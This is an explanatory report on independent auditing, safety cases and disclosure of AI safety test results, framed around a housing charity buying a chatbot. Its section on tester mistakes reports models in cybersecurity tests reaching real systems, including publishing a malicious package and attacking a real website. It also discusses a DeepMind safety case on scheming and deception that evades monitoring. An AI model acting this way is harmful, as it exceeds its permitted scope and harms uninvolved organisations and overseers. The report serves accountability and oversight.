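| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an API, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic failures of safeguards | Anything the company hides, and gaps between its documents and its practice |
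| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of incidents and decisions, and staff from several departments | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden projects | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

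To illustrate a level 1 finding, Brundage and colleagues imagine an auditor who spent three weeks testing a system through an API and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Like the charity's developer, this auditor could report only that the tests had found no failure, but the finding would at least come from an outsider.

Level 2 would be much more useful to the charity. These auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests and examine its unpublished records. They could find out if the developer had tested its model on whole conversations about self-harm, got poor results, and published only the results for single messages. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover cases where AI facilitates self-harm, as well as more dramatic risks such as cyberattacks.

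None of the levels would cover the vendor's chatbot. Brundage and colleagues warn against *abstraction errors*, in which someone tests a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. The charity made this error when it recorded a result about a model in its minutes as a statement about a chatbot. A vendor that advertised its developer's level 2 audit would encourage the same mistake.

Cost is another obstacle. A level 1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though these estimates carry "very high uncertainty". Few charities could pay that alone. But a thousand organisations that use the same model could share a level 1 audit for $300 to $600 each, if someone organised them and the developer agreed to give an auditor access.

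In January 2026 they considered only level 1 immediately achievable. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for leading developers generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to downgrade or withdraw the finding when those conditions change. Vendors would then have less excuse for quoting outdated results in their fact sheets.

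Their position on payment is close to the lesson from Gujarat. They argue that an auditor's fee must never depend on the result, but concede that this isn't enough if the company can choose a different auditor the next year. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to provide the money. They wanted progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026.

Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain from more demand for audits, so readers have reason to be a little cautious about the paper's recommendation to buy more of them. Still, the levels seem sensible, and contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

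### What an outside review of DeepMind's argument found

A review needs no special access if the developer publishes its reasoning. Google DeepMind has published a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months and had little contact with the company.

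DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. The company argued that a model could do this only if it matched the best humans at stealth and was sufficiently aware of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't meet both conditions.

The reviewers disputed the claim that severe harm requires a lot of stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released bad code and lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change got past the ordinary checks on an important system without any stealth, and the reviewers think a model might cause harm the same way.

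The reviewers count a financial loss as severe harm only if it exceeds $1 billion, so the Knight Capital incident is not really a counterexample. The CrowdStrike incident is, and one counterexample is enough to show that the premise needs more support. Both incidents were accidents, though, and a company might detect deliberate sabotage more easily than a mistake.

The reviewers lacked much of the information they needed. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" included added tools, memory and filters, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also didn't know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it as research. They recommend that reviewers obtain this information, along with a justification for how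 long the argument remains valid.

Some of the trustees' questions to their manager are similar, such as which system the developer tested and where it would operate. Six reviewers with about four person-months between them couldn't answer these from DeepMind's published documents, so nobody should blame an operations manager who can't answer them either.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for releasing its tests so that others could run them. Their criticism depended on this openness, and they would have had much less to criticise if a developer had published only "the model met our requirements".

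### METR's access to Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has looked much further inside a leading developer. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. Its independence from Anthropic has varied between projects, mostly because what it could see and publish has differed.

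In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR had seen some non-public material and found, in the original version of its review, that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. It later updated the review.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions after the company commented on a draft. Readers can know this only because the researchers disclosed the terms.

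METR got far more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, including test scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

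#### Where METR and Anthropic disagree

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports.

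METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The index is Anthropic's own, so METR was partly reanalysing the company's numbers. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, citing staff's estimates of their own productivity, gathered partly through informal polls. These estimates are weaker evidence because people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

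Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

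His argument is similar to Evolv's, and in both cases the public can't see the most important evidence. But METR told readers that a great deal was missing and how much this affected its conclusions. NCS4's readers were given an average of 2.7 for weapons detection and couldn't have known that it included a score of 1.3.

Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, since METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to come back. Anthropic has invited METR back even after it published criticism, which is encouraging, but a less tolerant developer could stop inviting its critics.

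Although none of this concerns distressed tenants, the same terms would matter as much if a developer invited outsiders to check its tests on self-harm. A manager who reported only that "independent experts agreed the risk was low" would leave out the disagreement about the threshold and the missing evidence.

### When the tester makes the mistake

An independent tester can also get the test wrong. In 2026, models meant to attack imaginary computer systems in tests reached real ones because the test environments were misconfigured.

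According to a commentary in SC Media, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models reached real systems from test environments run by an outside firm. In one, the model solved an exercise by publishing a malicious software package on a public site, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

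OpenAI disclosed a similar case in tests with Irregular, a company that runs such evaluations. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. Its target's made-up name belonged to a real website, which the model attacked, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular later found that the incidents its customers had disclosed came from the same fault in one test scenario. It fixed the fault and notified those affected.

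The mistake was easy to overlook because everyone assumed the environment was isolated. The tester had described it that way, and the developers accepted this description. Even a contract that lists every permitted target won't protect anyone if both sides are wrong about the environment.

The commentary proposes that testers keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, its actual network access, and the model's settings and safeguards. If a tester later finds a serious fault in a setup, it would have to tell every client whose tests used that setup, even if it found the fault while working for someone else. Clients could also ask the tester to check their old runs.

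This would help a charity more than most proposals written for large AI companies would. Suppose the housing federation's tester discovers in March that its December test of the chatbot was run with the vendor's crisis filter switched off, or on a newer model than tenants use. If it had kept a proper record, it could work out within an hour which charities had received a misleading result. Otherwise it might not be able to tell, and the trustees would go on relying on the December report.

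The proposal also has drawbacks. Testers would need to keep records for longer, and clients could receive so many notices about trivial faults that they stop reading them. The commentary therefore limits the duty to notify to material faults in a setup that the client's own test used.

### What auditing rules would give a small deployer

The 2025 versions of two Californian bills take different approaches to outside checks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, and would let the public report misconduct by auditors. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers or their products against safety standards.

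With a register like the one in AB 1405, the charity's manager could check whether a vendor's auditor was enrolled. But enrolment isn't proof of competence, and under AB 1405 auditors report to the company they audit, so the charity might never see what they found. A certificate under SB 813 would be easier for the trustees to use but also easier to misread, because they would need to know whether it covered the developer's model or the vendor's chatbot, and whether the standard dealt with conversations about self-harm.

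According to KSL, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In September 2026 it reached a voluntary accord with six large technology companies that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The charity's vendor isn't one of the six.

For now, the charity's manager can learn more by asking who paid for any independent check the vendor cites, who chose the tests, and whether there is a longer private version that customers may read in confidence, as there was for Evolv.

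## Disclosure rules for safety test results

Evolv's customers could read the private report on its scanners only if they knew it existed and asked for it. A *disclosure rule* sets out what a developer or vendor must tell the people who rely on a test result, and in what form, rather than leaving that choice to the seller. The form matters because a housing charity might learn nothing useful from a 300-page document, even if it contains every result the developer has.

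### Publishing a result and making it usable

Scientists have had similar trouble with research data. *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, called for "intelligent openness" rather than a simple duty to publish more. People must be able to find the data (*accessible*), understand them (*intelligible*), judge how reliable they are (*assessable*) and use them (*usable*).

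The developer published its result on 300 messages, so the result is accessible. It is also intelligible to anyone who knows why the word "single" matters. But the trustees can't assess it without knowing who or what marked the answers, and they can't use it to decide about a different configuration.

Publishing more pages wouldn't fix this. A member of the group wrote in *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012) that large-scale disclosure usually can't meet the four conditions, and that preparing data properly costs 1 to 10% of research funding. At that rate, a vendor that spent £10,000 testing its chatbot would need another £100 to £1,000 to explain the results well.

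Scientists are supposed to take nobody's word for anything, but the Royal Society acknowledges that most people can't follow most science. Even an immunologist probably understands little cosmology. Instead of examining the evidence, most citizens have to base their trust on what they can judge about scientists' practices and standards. The Society therefore wanted scientists to identify the data that matter most to the public and prepare those data for the ways non-specialists are likely to use them. It expected this to take far more effort than sharing data with other specialists.

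For AI, that means writing a separate document for trustees, not just adding a chapter to the system card. The group accepted limits on disclosure to protect commercial value, privacy, safety and security, so a vendor could keep its instructions to the model secret and still state what it had tested.

### What studies of short forms have measured

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence that a short document can help. The researchers worked with 12 people in focus groups to design a card that sets out an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, data, accuracy and contact details. They then recruited 235 Americans: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public.

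Each participant wrote two emails supporting or opposing an AI system, one using the card and one using a full report. The two hypothetical systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Two of the researchers marked the emails out of five without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Mark with report | Mark with card | Time with report | Time with card |
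| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Changing the format from a report to a card made a large difference. Members of the public using the card wrote better emails than compliance experts using the report, and in just over half the time.

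However, the marks don't show that anyone understood the systems better. An email scored well if it was specific, made a clear recommendation, and covered topics such as risks, benefits and safeguards. The card has a section for most of these, so a writer could score well by borrowing a phrase from each. A writer could also quote the card's accuracy figure without asking what data it came from. Bogucka and colleagues also recorded time, usability, preference and the participants' comments, but none of these measures tested comprehension directly. A trustee needs to suspect that the card leaves something out, as did one developer, who liked it less because "there may be something missing in the big picture".

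In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people a label for AI models that resembled the European energy label on a washing machine, with coloured grades for accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness. Most liked it, but one thought "robustness" meant that the model "hallucinates very little", when it referred to how well the model performs on inputs that someone has altered to cause errors. Others couldn't tell how the separate grades produced the overall one.

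These misunderstandings came up in conversation, and Fischer and colleagues didn't test comprehension. Eleven of the 16 participants had at least built simple AI models, and nobody without any understanding of AI applied to take part, so trustees would probably misunderstand more.

The interviewees also paid more attention to energy use after seeing it on the label. Whoever decides what goes on the label therefore influences what buyers care about. A label that lists a chatbot's speed but not its untested uses would steer a charity towards a fast chatbot.

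Bracamonte and colleagues compared short and long versions of a model card among non-experts. According to a summary by Bogucka and colleagues, readers found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short one slightly reduced how trustworthy the AI seemed. Both findings describe readers' impressions, and a small loss of trust could be an improvement if the AI didn't deserve that trust.

People's impressions of an AI system can easily improve without their learning anything more about it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people feel that they understood an AI system's decisions better, and also made them trust it more. People whose sense of understanding rose further tended to gain more trust, though this doesn't establish a cause. Pfeuffer (2026) deliberately used hypothetical AI products to study how trustworthy people perceive a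 product to be, regardless of how trustworthy it is, so the study can't show whether anyone's trust became more accurate.

An experiment with trustees would have to include a fault for them to find. Researchers could describe a product whose safety test left out its main use, give some boards a short card and others a full report, and count how many in each group noticed the omission. The existing studies support only the more modest conclusion that short forms save time and help people argue a case. Those benefits still matter when nobody on the board would read a longer document.

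### Cards that describe the test

The cards and labels in these studies mostly describe an AI system. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a card that describes the test and the people who ran it. It has six parts:

- who the auditors are, and what they know about the subject;
- what they evaluated, and what would make the finding out of date;
- how they did it;
- what access, time and money they had;
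- who chose them and who paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get an error corrected.

For each part, the auditors also give their reasons, assumptions and the limits of their work. If the testers of Evolv's scanner had completed such a card honestly, schools would have known who chose the tests and who paid for them.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports published from 2023 to 2025, rating each part and principle from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.86. The reports scored highest on describing their limits (1.30) and what the testers had evaluated (1.25), and much lower on access and resources (0.35) and on how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). Reports from outside testers scored hardly higher overall than those from developers. All seven outside reports, including those from METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, scored zero on selection and payment.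 METR has since become much more open about its terms with developers, as its 2026 reviews of Anthropic show.

These scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so a tester who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for the part on review.

EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* is a guide to a public collection of test results for thousands of models. A reader can look up a model and see which results came from its developer and which from outsiders, which risks nobody has reported on, and whether another tester could repeat the tests. Only about 3% of the scores come with a complete description of the test setup.

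EvalEval treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim intentionally not made". If a developer doesn't name its grader, for example, it has made no claim that the grader was good, and the reader shouldn't assume one. The collection marks missing details "not reported" and never fills them in with estimates. EvalEval also warns readers not to treat a missing score as a low one.

That last rule is compatible with the unravelling argument, on which buyers should expect the worst of a silent seller. A public record should not include a failure that nobody observed, but the charity can still refuse to buy until it sees a result. The word "intentionally" is probably unfair to some developers, who may have forgotten a detail. Still, the convention is useful because it makes the developer responsible for supplying the missing information, without anyone having to prove why it was missing.

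The charity's manager could use the collection to find out whether anyone besides the developer had tested the model's safety. The collection wouldn't help with the chatbot, because it covers models, not the products that small vendors build on them.

### What current laws require

Most AI disclosure laws direct information to regulators, other companies or the public, and few provide anything written for deployers.

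| Rule | Status | Who must tell whom | What the charity would receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Starts in December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products | Providers of high-risk systems tell their deployers | Nothing for an ordinary chatbot |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Applies since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models tell vendors that build on them | Nothing directly |
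| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models tell the public | Public reports, mainly about catastrophes |
| Colorado's revised AI act | Due to start in January 2027 | Developers of tools that influence important decisions tell deployers | Nothing, unless the chatbot influenced such decisions |
| US rule on AI in health records | Applied from January 2025, with repeal proposed that December | Makers of certified health-record software tell its users | Nothing, though a clinic could benefit |

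Article 13 comes closest to what the Royal Society wanted. It requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, the metrics used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system works for particular groups of people. If Article 13 applied to the charity's chatbot, the vendor would have to provide this information about its own product. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the chatbot probably isn't one.

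Article 53 requires the developer to give the vendor enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how to integrate it, and information about the data used to train and test it, but it doesn't list test results. Article 53 also requires developers to document their evaluation results, but only for regulators who ask to see them. A vendor could argue that it can't understand a model's limits without the results, but even if it won that argument, Article 53 wouldn't oblige it to pass them on to the charity.

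California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a report when they release one. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part in them. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

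A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer that exaggerated how well its model handles self-harm wouldn't break this ban. The charity might find the law's more basic requirements more useful, such as a list of the languages the model supports.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers to tell deployers how they had evaluated a high-risk system for performance and discrimination, but the legislature rewrote it in 2026, before those duties began. The new version still requires developers to tell deployers about a tool's intended uses and known limitations, but it covers only tools that influence decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. It would matter to a charity whose chatbot ranked applicants for a flat.

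The American rule on health records gave users the most information. Makers of certified health-record software had to let users see up to 31 details about a predictive tool supplied with it, including its purpose, uses to avoid, and how well it had performed. For some items, such as testing on outside data, the software had to show when no information was available, so a clinic considering a sepsis tool could have seen that there was none on how it performed elsewhere. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping these requirements. The rule covered only health-record software, so it would not have helped a clinic that bought a separate chatbot for its website.

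### Deception law as a backstop

If no disclosure law applies, a vendor may say nothing about safety, but it can't lie. American law bans deceptive acts in commerce, and the FTC can treat a misleading omission as deception if it would matter to a buyer's choice. Some schools got the right to cancel their contracts with Evolv through the FTC's enforcement of this law.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their systems away from accurate answers, for example to serve a political aim. Its earlier AI work had largely concerned exaggerated claims about what a product can do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The proposal leaves out ordinary errors and hallucinations, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. It therefore wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives a tenant bad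 advice by mistake, and it isn't about safety tests as such.

It requires disclosures to be clear, prominent and persistent, so a company can't bury them in its terms of service. That requirement would suit a safety statement well. A vendor that tells its chatbot not to discuss drug doses might also be unsure whether that instruction counts as suppressing accuracy. The summary on Mondaq advises companies to list their safety layers and justify each in writing.

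The FTC's proposed policy statement may never have much force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reports that the FTC had not finalised the proposal after comments closed on 31 July, and had no test for distinguishing deliberate steering from an honest mistake. Noble and Tsukayama's *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) objects that the government is not allowed to decide what is true. It calls on the FTC to withdraw the proposal and focus on protecting consumers.

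Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* says the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about those capabilities. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, though an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

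States can also bring such cases. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that each sued in its own courts. The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading users into believing ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing.

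OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and some of the allegations may concern events before then. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) quotes a company spokesman as saying "No system is perfect". The states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm. No court has yet established any of the allegations, and eight separate courts may reach different conclusions.

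Deception cases over claims such as "adequate testing" are difficult because the parties can argue for years about what counts as adequate. They would have much less to argue about if a company had claimed to have tested 300 conversations but had tested only 30. The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies dealt with a similar problem by requiring the company to explain its error rate.

Deception law is also slow to enforce. A ruling against a vendor might come years after a tenant follows bad advice, and a small vendor may have closed by then. An attorney general with a limited budget is more likely to sue OpenAI than the firm that sold a chatbot to a few housing charities.

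### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that lawmakers should largely give up on requiring companies to disclose information. They say these requirements are very common but very unsuccessful, because they depend on too many people doing their part well. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must explain it properly, and recipients must read it, understand it and use it to make better decisions.

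Disclosure usually fails first with its recipients, even intelligent ones. Many people would rather not make complicated decisions, and they skip the documents meant to help them. A single disclosure may be too long to absorb, and even short ones compete for attention with all the others a person receives. Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't expect simpler wording to solve this, because a complicated choice remains complicated even when described in simple words.

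They also think disclosure can do harm. Lawmakers may choose it over a rule that would protect the public better, because it costs the government little and offends few people. Disclosure can also protect the seller. If the charity's vendor writes that it hasn't tested whole conversations, and a tenant is later harmed by one, the vendor can say it warned the trustees.

This last objection is serious for the charity's tenants, who will never see the vendor's statement and can't refuse the risk. A rule that every such chatbot must pass distressed people to a human would protect them even if no trustee read anything.

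Some of the other objections apply less to a board than to a shopper clicking through terms and conditions on a phone. The trustees rarely make such a purchase, have a legal duty to consider it, and can put a single page on the agenda.

A disclosure can also work when few of its intended recipients read it. A vendor that has to write "not tested" beside "whole conversations" may test a few before it signs. Competitors, journalists and trade bodies may read what trustees miss. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that such rules succeed when the information fits into decisions that buyers and sellers already make. They and others cite the hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed since 1998, which diners see at the door when they are deciding whether to eat there.

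The evidence that these restaurant hygiene grades improved health is contested, even though they are the favourite example of people who defend disclosure. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that restaurants became cleaner and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning after the grades began. Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019 and concluded that an unusual salmonella outbreak before the grades began explained the apparent health benefit.

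Ben-Shahar and Schneider suggest that people often want advice more than data. Several participants in the focus groups for the impact card seemed to share this preference. One wanted a star rating for safety, and another wanted to know straight away how safe a product was and who had certified it. A federation of housing charities could give such advice, which would probably help more boards than any form would. But a verdict like "suitable for housing charities" leaves out the same conditions as "passed its safety tests", so the federation would still need the facts behind it.

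### A one-page statement for the charity's chatbot

The trustees don't need a new law to ask for a better document. They could make a one-page statement a condition of the contract, with fields that the vendor can't rename, merge or leave blank. Suppose the vendor has run no tests of its own and knows of no results except the developer's. It would have to write something like this:

| Field | The vendor's entry | What the field prevents |
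| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | Tested: the developer's model, without our instructions and filters. On sale: our chatbot, which has both. | Giving the chatbot credit for the model's result |
| Conditions | Single messages about self-harm, in English. | Calling a narrow test "safety tests" |
| Number of trials | 300 messages. A model that gives 1 unsafe answer in 100 could still get this result. | Hearing "none found" as "never happens" |
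| Failures | No unsafe answers. We don't know what the developer counted as unsafe. We have run no other tests and know of no other results. | Leaving out a bad result |
| Untested uses | Our finished chatbot. Whole conversations. Other languages. Messages about arrears or eviction that hint at self-harm. | Taking silence for good news |
| Tester | The developer, which sells access to the model. We haven't seen its messages and don't know who or what marked the answers. | Mistaking a seller's result for an outsider's |
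| Date | The day of the test and the day we signed this page. | Relying on a result for a model that has since changed |
| Duty to correct | We will write to the board within five working days if the model, our instructions or our filters change, or if we learn that an entry is wrong. | Leaving the charity with a statement that is no longer true |

The charity should write the list of uses itself and have the vendor mark each one as tested or untested. The operations manager knows what tenants write about, and the vendor may not. A vendor that wrote the list could also fill it with uses irrelevant to the charity, such as poetry.

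The entry on trials gives the risk as 1 in 100 because, as Bogucka and colleagues report from earlier research, people who struggle with numbers understand risks better as frequencies than as percentages. "We don't know" is an acceptable answer in any field. A small vendor often won't know, and punishing it for saying so would encourage guesses. If enough buyers see "we don't know" beside the same developer's name, they can ask that developer for the specific information that is missing.

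Fixed fields also make misleading statements riskier for the vendor. "Rigorously tested" is too vague to be false, but "We have run no other tests" is false if the vendor ran ten conversations and deleted them. If the charity found out, it could rely on the contract as well as deception law, without having to argue about what "rigorously" means.

None of the fields can show whether a vendor is lying. The trustees would see the same page whether the vendor had deleted those ten conversations or never run them, and they could find out which only through an audit or from a former employee. The fields also can't fix a poor test, such as one that counts every refusal as a safe answer. A kind of message that neither the charity nor the vendor has thought of won't appear under "untested uses". And if every vendor writes "untested" beside every use, the disclosures will be honest but won't help the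 trustees choose between chatbots.

The trustees may also see only a summary of the statement. A manager in a hurry could report that "the vendor has disclosed its test results", which is true but leaves them no better informed about the results. The vendor should therefore address the statement to the board, the manager should circulate it in full, and the charity should attach it to the minutes instead of summarising it there.
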